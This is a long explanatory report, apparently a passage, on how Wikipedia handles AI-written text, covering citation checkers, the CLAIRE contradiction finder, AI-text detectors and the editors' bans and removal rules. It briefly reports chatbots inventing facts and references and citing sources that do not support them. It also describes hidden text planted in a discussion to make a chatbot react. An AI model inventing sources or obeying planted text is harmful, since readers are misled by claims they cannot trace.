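| 200 | 160 | 40 | 80 | 33% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 70% |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 98 | 86% |

The first row resembles the worst articles in Wiki Education's audit, where nearly every cited sentence failed verification. An editor can trust almost every flag the tool raises in articles like these, but in a carefully written article most of its flags will be false alarms.

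Alaexis's experience is close to the bottom of the table, with a real accuracy problem in roughly two to five of every 100 references checked. If the tool wrongly flags 15% of good citations, it would also raise about 14 false alarms per 100 references, so between three-quarters and nine-tenths of its flags would be wrong.

Other estimates of the share of unsupported claims are far higher. Walden and colleagues put it at 26.5% for cited claims in the body of Wikipedia biographies, and the published version, *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2026), gives about 30%. In the Foundation's sample, the researcher judged about a quarter of the first 51 claims unsupported and another quarter only partly supported.

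These numbers measure different things. Walden and colleagues divided sentences into small claims, so one missing detail counted as a failure, and they could consult only sources that anyone can read online. Their labels came from GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model. The 51 claims in the Foundation's sample all came from people with fewer than ten edits. Alaexis counted only the problems that remained after a manual check, so the lower figure is a better guide to how often a checker will find something for an experienced editor to fix.

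### What automatic deletion would remove

A publisher could let the checker delete whatever it flags. In the example with 100 claims, 76 would remain, four of them unsupported, so the unsupported share would fall from 20% to about 5%. But the checker would also delete eight sound claims, a tenth of those in the article. The four remaining unsupported claims would also look more trustworthy because they had passed a check.

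The trade-off is much worse in an article where only two of 100 claims are unsupported. On average, the program would delete nearly ten supported claims and fewer than two unsupported ones.

How the checker treats unreadable sources matters even more. Suppose it can't open the sources for 40 of the 100 claims, and 32 of those 40 are sound. If it treats an unreadable source as a failed citation, it deletes all 32, plus about five sound claims whose sources it could read, so the article loses about 37 of its 80 sound claims. If it instead leaves those 40 claims alone, the article loses only about five sound claims, but about half of the 20 unsupported claims stay in.

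Deleting a whole sentence can also remove facts that the sources support. If a program deleted the sentence about the public appeal from the revised footbridge article, the article would lose the date of the reopening, which source B supports. Even when a tool correctly flags a claim that its cited source doesn't support, the claim may be true and need only a better source, so deleting it can remove accurate information.

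For these reasons, volunteers and developers who discuss such tools mostly propose warnings. One editor suggested a bot that would mark a doubtful passage with the date of the check and the type of problem. Alaexis is wary of a filter that acts on edits directly, because false alarms could discourage new contributors.

The Foundation is also considering a list of doubtful edits for experienced reviewers, so that they spend less time opening references. Wikipedia's visual editor recorded 78,460 edits that added a citation in December 2025. If a checker could read half the sources, it would process about 40,000 edits a month. If each edit contained one claim and 5% of the claims were unsupported, the checker in the example would correctly flag 1,600 edits a month and wrongly flag 3,800.

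### Contradictions between articles

When no program can open a source, another Wikipedia article may still reveal an error by contradicting the claim. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a system designed to find such contradictions. CLAIRE takes a claim that states a single fact, searches Wikipedia for passages that might contradict it, looks up ambiguous names and technical terms, and scores the likelihood of a contradiction from 0 to 1.

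In one example, the French nobleman François de Bourbon-Montpensier received a title in 1515, but a table elsewhere on Wikipedia dated it 23 years earlier. An ordinary fact-checker may stop once it finds a passage that supports 1515, whereas CLAIRE keeps searching for one that contradicts it.

Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 claims drawn at random from the November 2024 English Wikipedia. It flagged 44 as contradicting another statement in the encyclopedia, and people confirmed 23 of them, so nearly half the flags were false alarms. The confirmed cases imply that about 3.3% of English Wikipedia's claims have such a contradiction, plus or minus 1.7 points. This is a minimum because CLAIRE misses some contradictions.

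WikiCollide is a benchmark, assembled with CLAIRE, of 955 claims that people labelled consistent or inconsistent. More than half of the inconsistencies were numerical, and many of those were differences of a single year or unit. On the test portion, CLAIRE with GPT-4o was right 69.3% of the time. Labelling every claim consistent would have scored 59%, and a simpler system with one search and one judgement scored 69.0%.

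CLAIRE's other main score was 75.1%, the chance that it rates a random inconsistent claim as more suspicious than a random consistent one. Most of the benchmark's claims were chosen because a preliminary search had found a possible conflict, so they were harder to judge than ordinary text. GPT-4o is also long out of date, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

Many of CLAIRE's false alarms came from differences that an encyclopedia should keep. It mixed up people with the same name, compared figures from different years, and treated a rounded number as a contradiction. It also sometimes treated two people's opposing beliefs, or two scholarly interpretations of the same event, as a factual conflict. An editor who responded by deleting one interpretation could give the other undue weight in a previously balanced article.

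Another benchmark, WikiContradict, tests how models handle contradictory retrieved passages. It contains 253 hand-checked cases, according to The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper. Semnani and colleagues note that it relied on warning tags editors had placed on articles, and that editors have since resolved many of the tagged conflicts.

Eight experienced editors each spent half an hour looking for contradictions in one article with CLAIRE, and half an hour on another article with any search engine or chatbot they liked. They found 64.7% more contradictions with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight felt more confident. The researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several contradictions, so the benefit on an ordinary page would probably be smaller.

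A contradiction shows that something is wrong but not which article to correct, so the editor still has to consult the original sources. The method also can't find an error that every relevant article repeats, such as a false date that has spread from one AI-written entry into the others.

### Can a model check another model's text?

Models probably check citations better than they write them. A model that writes an article may rely on memory and add a footnote afterwards, whereas a model that checks a citation is given the source. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, answered eight questions about scientific articles with 86% to 98% accuracy. The paper also cites Wu and colleagues, who found that about 30% of the statements GPT-4o made with web search had no support in their cited sources. These results fit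 the idea that a model can read a paper fairly well and still cite badly, though the two tasks are not directly comparable.

Models trained on similar text may share errors. If one model changes "might ease" to "eased" because the shorter wording is more natural, a second model checking the text may overlook the change. A checker may also approve a true claim that is missing from the source, because the checker learned the fact in training.

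The cost of shared errors is easy to calculate for two checkers that each have the 80% catch rate and 10% false-alarm rate used above. With 20 unsupported claims and 80 sound ones, the averages are:

| Rule for flagging a claim | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag it, errors independent | 12.8 | 0.8 | 6% |
| Either flags it, errors independent | 19.2 | 15.2 | 44% |
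| Either rule, errors identical | 16 | 8 | 33% |

A second checker adds nothing if it makes exactly the same errors as the first. Real pairs of models probably share some errors, but neither the CLAIRE experiments nor the Wikimedia test measured how many. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the LLM judge altered factuality scores more than any of their five training methods did. Different models evidently don't make all the same errors, which also makes a verdict from any one of them less reliable.

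A claim-source checker reads the source that the article cites, so its evidence is less independent of the article than that of Saeed and Razniewski, who kept an article's wording out of their search for evidence. Grokipedia's sentence about Guy Verhofstadt cited a conversation with Grok, and a checker could approve that citation because the conversation does contain the claim. Catching the problem would require a separate check of the source's reliability.

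If a checker quotes a sentence that supports the claim, as Phlsph7's script tried to do, an editor can confirm the verdict in seconds. A verdict of "not supported" comes with no such sentence, so the editor may have to search the whole source. False alarms are therefore among the slowest verdicts to resolve, and an editor who has investigated nine in a row may dismiss the tenth flag even if it is correct.

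Wiki Education asks contributors to supply the supporting passages by hand, and in mid-2026 it was still looking for an automated method. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Consider the reference popup as an entry point* proposes letting readers open a footnote, ask whether the source supports the sentence, and get instructions for fixing the problem if it does not. Many of those readers would have less experience than Wikipedia's regular editors in recognising a false alarm.

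## Tests of AI-text detectors as a way to choose what to check

A claim-source checker has to open the cited source, and often it can't. An AI-text detector needs only the text, so it can scan every new edit. But it estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a passage, while an editor needs to know whether the passage is true, sourced and balanced. Detectors therefore help editors choose what to check only if AI-written text is false, unsourced or unbalanced more often than human text is.

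### What a detector measures

Trained detectors learn from large collections of text labelled as human or AI. Zero-shot detectors are not trained this way and usually measure how predictable the words are to a language model. Both produce a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written.

Detector scores are easy to misread. Pangram divides a long text into windows and flags each one that it rates more than 75% likely to contain AI text. The organisers of NeurIPS, an AI conference that ran Pangram on 969 submissions in 2026, point out that a score of 100% means it flagged every window, not that a model wrote every word. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked Pangram first of seven detectors but treats the results of all seven as signals of style, not proof of authorship.

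Changing 1913 back to 1911 in the revised footbridge paragraph would correct a false fact but probably wouldn't change the detector's score. The score also can't reflect the omission of the penny toll, because a detector isn't given the old version.

Editors can still use a flag to decide what to check first. Wiki Education uses Pangram this way because its audit of 178 articles found that flagged text often fails verification. The audit did not measure how often unflagged articles fail, so it does not show how much the flag helps.

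### Accuracy on realistic editing tasks

Most tests of detectors use articles that a model wrote from only a title. *WETBench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks closer to what Wikipedia editors want from LLMs: writing a section's opening paragraph from retrieved material, summarising an article as a lead section, and rewriting biased text neutrally. Four models did these tasks in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese, and eight detectors were tested on distinguishing the results from human text. Trained detectors averaged 78% accuracy and zero-shot detectors 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

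The larger successor, by Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026), in *TSM-BENCH*, has about 153,000 texts, six models and twelve detectors. It also adds a task in which the model continues a paragraph that a person began. Four ready-made detectors scored above 93% on English articles that GPT-4o had written from a title, but only 47% to 73% on the editing tasks. In a separate test, two trained detectors and seven zero-shot ones had these average accuracies in English:

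| Task | Trained detectors | Zero-shot detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising an article | 91% | 62% |
| Writing an opening paragraph | 87% | 59% |
| Continuing a human paragraph | 85% | 53% |
| Neutralising a paragraph | 80% | 59% |
| Neutralising a sentence | 64% | 55% |

A neutralised sentence is short and keeps most of its human wording, so it gives a detector little evidence. The left-hand column also favours the detectors, because the researchers trained each one on the same task, language and model that they tested it on. An editor looking at a suspicious paragraph doesn't know which model, if any, wrote it or for what task. When Quaremba and colleagues trained a detector on one task and tested it on others, the best average in English was 72%, and for two of the four tasks it was close to guessing.

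Part of the problem was that one detector, trained on articles written from titles, had learned to rely heavily on formatting symbols such as "==" and "#", which a rewritten paragraph may not contain.

Language also affects how well detectors work, though the evidence is mixed. Binoculars, a zero-shot detector, did slightly better on Vietnamese opening paragraphs (66%) than on English ones (58%) after the researchers tuned its threshold for each language. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that Binoculars caught only 15% of the AI text in a non-English benchmark.

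Neither Wikipedia benchmark includes Pangram, translation or any recent model, so their percentages are a poor guide to today's best tools. Their finding that detectors do best on text a model wrote from scratch and worst on light rewrites of human text is more likely to last. This is a problem for encyclopedias because light rewrites are the edits that put existing facts and qualifications at risk.

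### Pangram's record

Text from before ChatGPT can be used to test detectors for false positives, since almost none of it can be AI-written. Researchers working with Wiki Education ran student edits from 2015 to November 2022 through Pangram, which rated all of them human. Reagle (2026) did the same in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It* with 278 reading responses from a university course and also found no false positives.

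Zero false positives in 278 tests is encouraging, but a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would produce that result about one time in 16. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the study's 9,687 human-written English documents, which makes a false-positive rate above about 0.03% unlikely for text of that kind. The study excluded non-English text and messy web pages, and one author works for Pangram.

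Old Wikipedia text may also be too easy a test. Pangram lists Wikipedia articles among the human writing used to train version 3.1, so the training data may include some of the student edits.

Wiki Education found false positives mainly in bibliographies and outlines. It stopped sending alerts for those exercises and now removes everything except prose before a scan. Pangram also lists weak points in its detector: lists, reference sections and templated writing, which are all common in encyclopedias. The company reports slightly more false positives in version 3.3 on human writing that has gone through Google Translate, which matters for editions that rely on translation.

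Results also depend on which labels count as a flag. Pangram and GPTZero can both label a text "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false positives on essays written before ChatGPT when only the "AI" label counted, but many more when "mixed" counted too.

These tests on old human text can't show how much AI text Pangram misses. *Pangram 4 Technical Report*, by Pangram's makers (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026), gives a false-positive rate of 0.0041% and a false-negative rate of 0.34%. The makers have a product to sell, and results can be quite different on other texts. Desai and colleagues found that version 4.1 missed about 3% of wholly AI-written documents, roughly nine times the rate in the makers' report. On a live site, nobody has a list of the AI-written edits to compare with the flags, so the number missed is unknown.

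In Reagle's later results, Pangram flagged 42% of sampled student responses in autumn 2025 and 6% the next spring, after Reagle began giving AI-written responses a zero. Reagle can't tell whether students stopped using AI or got better at hiding it.

Wiki Education's count of false positives has a different flaw. Its *How do I respond to suspected AI edits and Pangram reports?* tells instructors to report a false positive when a student denies using AI and every claim in the draft checks out. The count would therefore include well-sourced AI drafts if the student denied using AI, and leave out badly sourced drafts that Pangram flagged but students wrote themselves.

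General-purpose models can now detect AI-written text too. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human documents and, like Pangram, caught 97% of the wholly AI-written ones. Such models can also quote the passages that led to a verdict, so an editor can examine them. They were less reliable when a model had rewritten or polished a person's text, and the best of them, Claude Fable 5.2, recognised 81% of those cases.

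### How many flags are wrong

As with claim-source checkers, the share of flags that are wrong depends on how common the problem is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. Out of 10,000 texts:

| AI-written texts | Caught | Missed | Human texts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (15%) | 1,350 | 150 | 85 | 6% |
| 500 (5%) | 450 | 50 | 95 | 17% |
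| 100 (1%) | 90 | 10 | 99 | 52% |

The first row is close to the share of new English Wikipedia articles and drafts that Pangram flagged in early 2026. The last row is close to Huang and colleagues' estimate of LLM influence on existing articles in some categories. The same detector could therefore be a good guide to which new pages to check but little better than a coin toss for existing ones.

A 1% false-positive rate is realistic for older tools. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work* reports that GPTZero and Copyleaks wrongly flagged 1% to 2% of 500 college application essays from the summer of 2022. Brooks and colleagues set their detectors to a 1% rate, so nearly one in five of GPTZero's flags on new English Wikipedia articles were probably false alarms. If Pangram's rate on Wikipedia prose is as low as 0.01%, it would flag about one human text in the last row instead of 99, and only about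 1% of its flags would be wrong.

Even a correct flag shows only that AI wrote the article, not whether its claims are supported. Flags could still help editors choose what to check. Suppose that, in the first row, 70% of the AI-written articles and 20% of the human-written ones contain unsupported claims (the 20% is invented for this example). There would be 2,750 faulty articles. An editor who checked the 1,435 flagged articles would find about 962 of them, compared with about 395 in a random sample of the same size.

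That saves a lot of effort, but the detector would leave nearly two-thirds of the faulty articles unflagged, most of them because people wrote them. If human-written articles were faulty as often as AI-written ones, the flags would save no effort. A publisher who deleted every flagged article would lose about 473 with no unsupported claims, including 68 written by people.

### Signs of AI style

Many editors have no detector and judge by how the text reads. The detection prompt in *READER* (2026) lists cues of AI text, including stock connectives such as "moreover", an unvarying tone, thorough but generic coverage, tidy paragraphs and formulaic endings. Encyclopedia writers also aim for an even tone and orderly coverage, so these cues are weaker evidence on Wikipedia than in a student's essay.

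The cues also differ between collections of text. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) compared human and AI writing in three datasets. Discourse markers (linking words such as "however") were more common in human writing in two datasets and in AI writing in the third. Sentence length varied less in the AI text in all three, but an editor can hardly judge that by eye in one paragraph.

Writing style also varies between companies' models. Desai and colleagues asked several models to explain how they recognised AI-written stories, news and opinion pieces. According to these explanations, GPT models hedge their claims and point out gaps in the evidence, Claude models put spaces around dashes and end quietly, and Gemini models pile up adjectives and attribute invented quotations to named sources. Invented quotations would be a serious fault in an encyclopedia, but careful hedging is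 often a virtue. Treating hedging as a sign of AI also conflicts with the prompt in *READER*, which treats confident abstraction as one.

These habits can change with a single release. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of texts by the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to its maker, but it attributed nearly all texts by the later Kimi K3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues suspect that the newer model learned from Claude's output. A list of telltale phrases can go out of date just as quickly, and anyone who has read the list can edit the phrases out. Wiki Education found that tone alone was not enough to judge by, since most of the edits it reverted had looked acceptable at first.

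Detectors' mistakes harm people whose natural writing style resembles a model's. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes the case of Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience. A prospective client rejected a sample she had written without AI because several detectors had flagged it, and she has since changed her style. In the Bloomberg test, the detectors sometimes wrongly flagged essays with nearly 100% certainty.

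Critics and defenders of detectors disagree about whether some groups face a higher risk of false positives. Timi Olagunju argued in the *Pan African Review* that detectors are biased against African writers, who have learned to write careful, formal English. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, a polemical defence of the tool, cites a test in which Pangram flagged none of 150 articles that the *Review* had printed before 2024. This is evidence against a strong bias in Pangram, at least for edited articles. Other detectors may do worse. Pangram reports that version 3.3 reduced false positives on non-native English, so its earlier versions made more of these errors.

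Under English Wikipedia's rules, editors should not act on style alone, but a suspected contributor may still have to justify the text. Reagle required students to link to their documents' version histories, which can show how a text developed. A Wikipedia contributor without such a record can offer the supporting quotations that Wiki Education asks for.

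## Review by editors, and the rules they have adopted

Software can help editors find claims that their sources don't support and text that AI may have written, but on Wikipedia people still decide what stays in an article. Since August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors have adopted increasingly broad rules for removing AI text without checking it claim by claim. Under the broadest of these rules, editors can undo months of one person's edits without reading them, which saves a great deal of work but can also remove accurate, sourced material.

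### How editors use models

Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025), in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, interviewed 16 editors who had used LLMs for their edits, eleven in calls averaging about an hour and five by email. The editors' experience ranged from about ten edits to more than 159,000. All 14 who named a model had used ChatGPT.

Editors used models for many jobs besides drafting. Some looked for sources, or for a technical term they could describe but not name. Others corrected grammar, reformatted tables, wrote code for charts or translated articles without breaking the links. One experienced editor was working on an article about a vegetable when ChatGPT suggested a section on a hybrid that the article didn't cover. He checked the facts and added the section. A newer editor, who had to pay for transport to reach a library, used AI to read up on subjects before making the trip.

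The interviewees said that AI output often broke all three of Wikipedia's core content rules. It contained praise such as "it's one of the best", which is not neutral, as well as made-up facts and references. One editor complained that Perplexity, an AI search service, sometimes cited no sources and sometimes cited commercial websites that exist to collect clicks.

Experienced editors said they heavily rewrote chatbot output. The editor with the most edits checked every word, looked up unfamiliar terms, asked friends and then edited the text extensively before publishing. Others toned down the praise or repaired links and references that ChatGPT had garbled in translation. Another generated the same answer several times and compared different chatbots, which is a weaker test because models can share errors.

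Newcomers found this work much harder. One read a chatbot's draft several times but couldn't tell which parts were suitable for Wikipedia until another editor pointed out what was wrong. An editor with 20 years of experience predicted that a new user would "accept, accept, accept" the suggestions.

Other editors quickly spotted and rejected several newcomers' AI text, while the experienced editors mostly reported that theirs was approved. One experienced editor received high praise for copyediting a section that ChatGPT had revised. The praise shows that another editor liked the prose, but not that anyone had checked it against the sources. The 20-year veteran noticed that other editors were correcting him less and took this as a sign that his work had improved, but fluent text may also attract less scrutiny.

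The interviews by Zhou and colleagues can show how people work and where they get stuck, but not how often AI edits contain errors, which the study did not set out to measure. The study also left out editors who refuse to use LLMs, and editors blocked for careless AI edits were probably unlikely to volunteer.

### How well reviewers spot problems

To find out how many errors human review catches, researchers would have to plant known errors in AI suggestions and count how many the reviewers remove. The interviews don't include such a count. The closest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found that most invented references in biology preprints survived expert review. Checking references is only a small part of a peer reviewer's job, so an editor looking for invented ones should catch more.

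Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup guide cites research on how well people recognise AI-written text. Heavy users of LLMs were right about 90% of the time, while people who seldom used them did only slightly better than chance. The guide warns that even an expert who tags ten pages as AI-written has probably accused one editor falsely.

Like a detector's flags, an expert's tags are less reliable when AI text is rare. If 15% of pages are AI-written, and the expert correctly identifies 90% of those and 90% of the human-written ones, nearly four in ten of the pages tagged as AI would be human-written. Editors can improve these odds by first searching for phrases typical of chatbots. The guide also advises them to find the edit that added the text, because anything added before 2023 is almost certainly human-written. Suspicious text turns out to be that old "startlingly often", according to the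 guide.

### Speedy deletion, August 2025

Deleting a Wikipedia article normally requires a seven-day discussion. In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors agreed that administrators could delete some AI-generated pages immediately, under a criterion called G15. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the argument that editors need a way to delete bogus content as quickly as people can generate it.

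Wikipedia's speedy deletion criterion G15 covers traces of AI writing that a careful human reader would have removed. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives as examples the chatbot phrase "Up to my last training update" and a computer science article that cites research on beetles. According to Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, G15 uses only the most objective and least contestable signs.

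According to 林, who checked the rules in October 2026, a high detector score is not a valid reason for speedy deletion, and a single faulty citation is not conclusive. The page's creator can object on the talk page. If an administrator has already deleted the page, the creator can ask that administrator to reconsider or request a formal review.

These limits probably keep wrongful deletions rare, but they also leave most of the problem unaddressed. In Wiki Education's audit, real sources that did not support the text were far more common than invented references. A contributor can also delete a chatbot's greeting without reading the article below it. According to Wikipedia's information page on large language models, the criterion seldom applies.

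### The ban on AI-written text, March 2026

English Wikipedia's first guideline on LLMs, from November 2025, was much narrower than the current one. As quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), it said editors should not use LLMs "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch". It did not cover changes to existing articles. On 20 March 2026, editors voted 44 to 2 for a broader version proposed by Lebleu. This version prohibits using LLMs to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions.

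One exception covers corrections to an editor's own writing. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models originally allowed a model to suggest "refinements", but by 27 March, when Boing Boing quoted it, the wording had narrowed to "basic copyedits". According to the information page, these include spelling, punctuation, simple formatting and small local changes, such as splitting an overlong sentence. Anything that requires fundamental rephrasing counts as rewriting.

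The rule protects existing text by letting editors use a chatbot to copyedit only their own writing. They may not paste in a paragraph that other people researched and negotiated and ask for better flow. The footbridge revision would therefore have broken the rule even if every fact had survived. When a copyedit is permitted, protecting the text still depends on human review.

The other exception allows translation from another language's Wikipedia. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that translators must know the original language well enough to confirm that the translation is correct. They also have to remove hallucinations and check the original article's sources. Translators who repeatedly fail to meet these requirements can face the sanctions described earlier.

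The guideline also cautions against judging by style, because some people naturally write like an LLM. Editors need stronger evidence before they impose sanctions, and should consider whether the text follows the core content rules and what else the person has recently written. The caution applies more clearly to sanctions than to removing text.

The information page favours removal more strongly. Editors normally have to name a specific problem when they remove text with a good-faith citation, but according to the page, those who are certain or nearly certain that a model wrote the text can remove it for that reason alone. Whoever adds or restores the text must show that it follows the rules. The page is not a policy or guideline, and according to one of its footnotes, editors very often can't be certain of a text's origin.

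Since 24 September 2026, English Wikipedia has also warned some contributors before they publish. Its visual editor can recognise longer passages copied from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek by hidden information that comes with the pasted text. Contributors must then either remove the passage or give a reason for keeping it. As 林 notes, the tool depends on this hidden information and doesn't check whether the sources support the text. The warning can encourage an honest newcomer to stop and think, but text without the hidden information won't trigger it.

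### The German rules

German Wikipedia's editors adopted a ban on AI-generated content in February 2026, a month before the English edition broadened its own. According to heise online, almost two-thirds of participants voted for it. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI generated content* reports that several opponents thought such a far-reaching decision should require a two-thirds majority. Others argued that the ban would leave Wikipedia "stuck in the past" as the use of AI in education grows.

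The two editions now permit much the same uses of AI. The German rules make exceptions for machine translation, AI-assisted error detection and research with AI. The English guideline has no separate exceptions for error detection or research because, according to the information page, its ban does not cover such indirect uses. The majorities differed more than the rules. The English vote was nearly unanimous, but with only 46 votes it is weak evidence of the views of editors who did not take part.

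### Presumptive removal

By June 2026, English Wikipedia also had a rule for contributors who had added AI text to many articles. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets editors assume that a series of one person's contributions breaks the rules and remove them without reviewing each edit. Three conditions must all be met:

1. The contributor is blocked for AI use, is inactive, or has disclosed AI use and agreed to a clean-up. Alternatively, editors have agreed on a noticeboard that presumptive removal is appropriate.
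2. If a block is still active, nobody is appealing or discussing it, and the contributor has had time to appeal, usually about a week.
3. The contributions match the timing and pattern of other edits that editors have judged very likely to be AI-generated.

"Inactive" here means having made no more than five edits to articles in the past 30 days, so a person who edits once a week would qualify if the other conditions were met.

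Editors can revert additions to existing articles immediately. Their edit summary should link to the guideline and to a discussion that justifies the removal, and should invite others to take responsibility for the text. They do not have to give a reason specific to the article. If the contributor is a page's only significant author, an editor can instead propose the whole page for deletion. If nobody removes the deletion notice within five days, an uninvolved administrator checks that the conditions apply and deletes the page. The conditions are about the contributor and the pattern of edits, so a page can meet them all even if its sources support every sentence.

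Any editor can restore removed text, but only after closely reviewing all of it and its sources. This can mean checking that the sources are reliable and support the text, that the material deserves its place in the article, that the tone is acceptable, and that the text doesn't infringe copyright. If others object, the editor must also get agreement to include it. Repeatedly restoring text that breaks the rules is likely to lead to sanctions.

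#### What volunteers save and what articles lose

An invented example shows the trade-off. A blocked contributor has added 600 cited claims to articles, 400 from a chatbot and 200 written by hand during the same months. The sources fail to support 70% of the chatbot's claims and 10% of the handwritten ones, so 300 of the 600 claims are unsupported. Checking each claim takes ten minutes.

| What the other editors do | Time needed | Unsupported claims left | Sound claims lost |
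|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything | None | 300 | 0 |
| Check 120 claims at random | 20 hours | about 240 | 0 |
| Check all 600 claims | 100 hours | 0 | 0 |
| Remove everything unread | Very little | 0 | 300 |

The table assumes that the checkers make no mistakes and delete every unsupported claim they find. It shows why volunteers want the power to remove all of the text without reading it. The contributor may have used a chatbot to produce the 400 claims in an afternoon, and few volunteers will spend 100 hours cleaning up after a stranger.

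Other good arguments support the rule. A reverted passage stays in the article's public history, where anyone can check and restore it. Wikipedia also has a form of presumptive deletion for copyright violations. And editors can reasonably prefer a gap to a paragraph with an even chance of being unsupported, especially in a biography of a living person.

But removing 300 sound claims is wrongful deletion on a large scale. Although the text remains in the page history, somebody has to notice that it is missing, and ordinary readers won't. Whoever restores it has to do the checking that both the contributor and the remover skipped, even if they had nothing to do with the AI edits.

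The rule also makes a mistake about a contributor more damaging than a mistake about a single paragraph. If editors wrongly conclude that a person has used AI for a year, hundreds of articles can lose material. The third condition reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because it relies on earlier judgements about which edits were AI-written.

Some of the removed text may also have been corrected since it was added. The cleanup guide notes that editors often correct errors in AI text without realising that AI produced them. Removing the text unread can discard those corrections along with the original errors. It can also leave a minority view with too much space if the contributor had added most of the material on the majority view. An editor who hadn't read the article wouldn't notice the imbalance.

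How much harm the rule does depends mainly on the share of claims that are unsupported, which a small sample would show fairly well. Checking 20 random claims from the example would take a little over three hours. If 18 failed, removing everything would probably lose little, but if only two failed, it would probably delete about nine supported claims for every unsupported one. The guideline does not require this check, but editors could do it before a noticeboard discussion.

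### Editors who say they were wrongly accused

One experienced editor in the interview study recalled that "being called out wrongly infuriated me". Another had seen people severely attack an article because AI had helped write it, and thought editors sometimes did this even when the edits were good.

In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion on a forum about running online communities, a contributor with 16 years' experience of Wikipedia says they were wrongly accused of adding AI text to an article they had mostly written themselves. They complained to English Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, which settles serious disputes between editors, and to the Wikimedia Foundation's safety team. They say the committee summarily dismissed the complaint and the safety team rejected it without giving a reason.

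The same contributor points to a dispute over the article on Fern Cave, a site in California that is culturally important to the Modoc people. They report that the article's author had to deny four times that they had used AI. The accuser had also hidden zero-size text in the discussion, apparently so that a chatbot would react to it if the author pasted in the exchange for help with a reply. The author's replies showed no reaction to the hidden text. This is weak evidence that the author wrote the replies unaided, and it doesn't show whether they used AI to write the article.

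The contributor also objects that the accuser discounted the author's Indigenous knowledge. That may be a separate problem, because Wikipedia excludes knowledge that no reliable source has published, whoever writes it. An accusation of AI use can easily get mixed up with an older dispute about which sources count.

These accounts give only the accused editors' side, and the dispute in the forum post was still going on. The accounts can't show how common false accusations are, and neither mentions presumptive removal. The post also refers to credible reports that several editors left German Wikipedia after what they considered unfair attacks over AI, though it doesn't name them.

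Researchers could measure wrongful deletion under the presumptive removal rule fairly easily. The guideline provides a standard edit summary, so they could search for it, take a random sample of the removed passages and compare each with its sources. They could also count how many passages were later restored, but that would underestimate wrongful deletions because restoring text takes a lot of work.

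### What role should AI have?

The strictest position is that models should write none of an encyclopedia's text. The main reason given in the March guideline is that AI text often breaks the core content rules, but some supporters also value human authorship for its own sake. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) describes the ban's aim as protecting a "purely human-written corpus". In *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026), the editor Barkeep49 hopes that readers will come to see the advantages of an encyclopedia written by people. Another editor, David Lovett, thinks the guideline isn't strict enough.

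If models learn to link each claim reliably to a source, the practical reason for a ban will weaken, but the reason based on human authorship won't. Under Wikipedia's core content rules, editors judge a statement by its sources, not by who wrote it, so accurate and balanced AI text would satisfy those rules.

A more permissive view is that AI should help editors without writing for them. The information page suggests using it to find repeated passages, contradictions between an article's text and its summary box, or ideas for new articles. The Wikimedia Foundation's strategy for 2025 to 2028, under the motto "Humans First", supports AI for research, quality checks and fighting vandalism. This kind of help is safer than drafting because a wrong suggestion does no damage until somebody acts on it. But a model that repeatedly suggests the same easily available sources can affect an article's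 balance, even if a person writes every word.

In June 2026, Jimmy Wales took a position close to the rules that editors have adopted. *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wales said newer models hallucinate less but that the problem remains "very, very bad". He would not let AI edit directly, though he thought AI agents could alert editors to niche news that they would otherwise miss. In 2025 he had proposed using AI to give people feedback when reviewers reject their drafts.

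Many of the experienced interviewees worked in a third way, letting a model propose wording and then checking and rewriting it. They said this helped them enter unfamiliar subjects and improved their accuracy. The March guideline rules out most of this on English Wikipedia, even for an editor who checks every word. That is a real drawback, but an exception for careful users would be hard to enforce because other editors can't see the checking behind the finished text. The editor Hannah Clover praised the new rule partly for its simplicity.

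Software could make human review more reliable. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an assistant should ask beginners which sources they would use before offering them any text, and should give experienced editors more freedom. Knowledge Pull Requests, described earlier, would let a reviewer approve individual claims before a model writes them into an article. Both ideas would make people's decisions more explicit, but neither ensures that someone in a hurry will open the sources.

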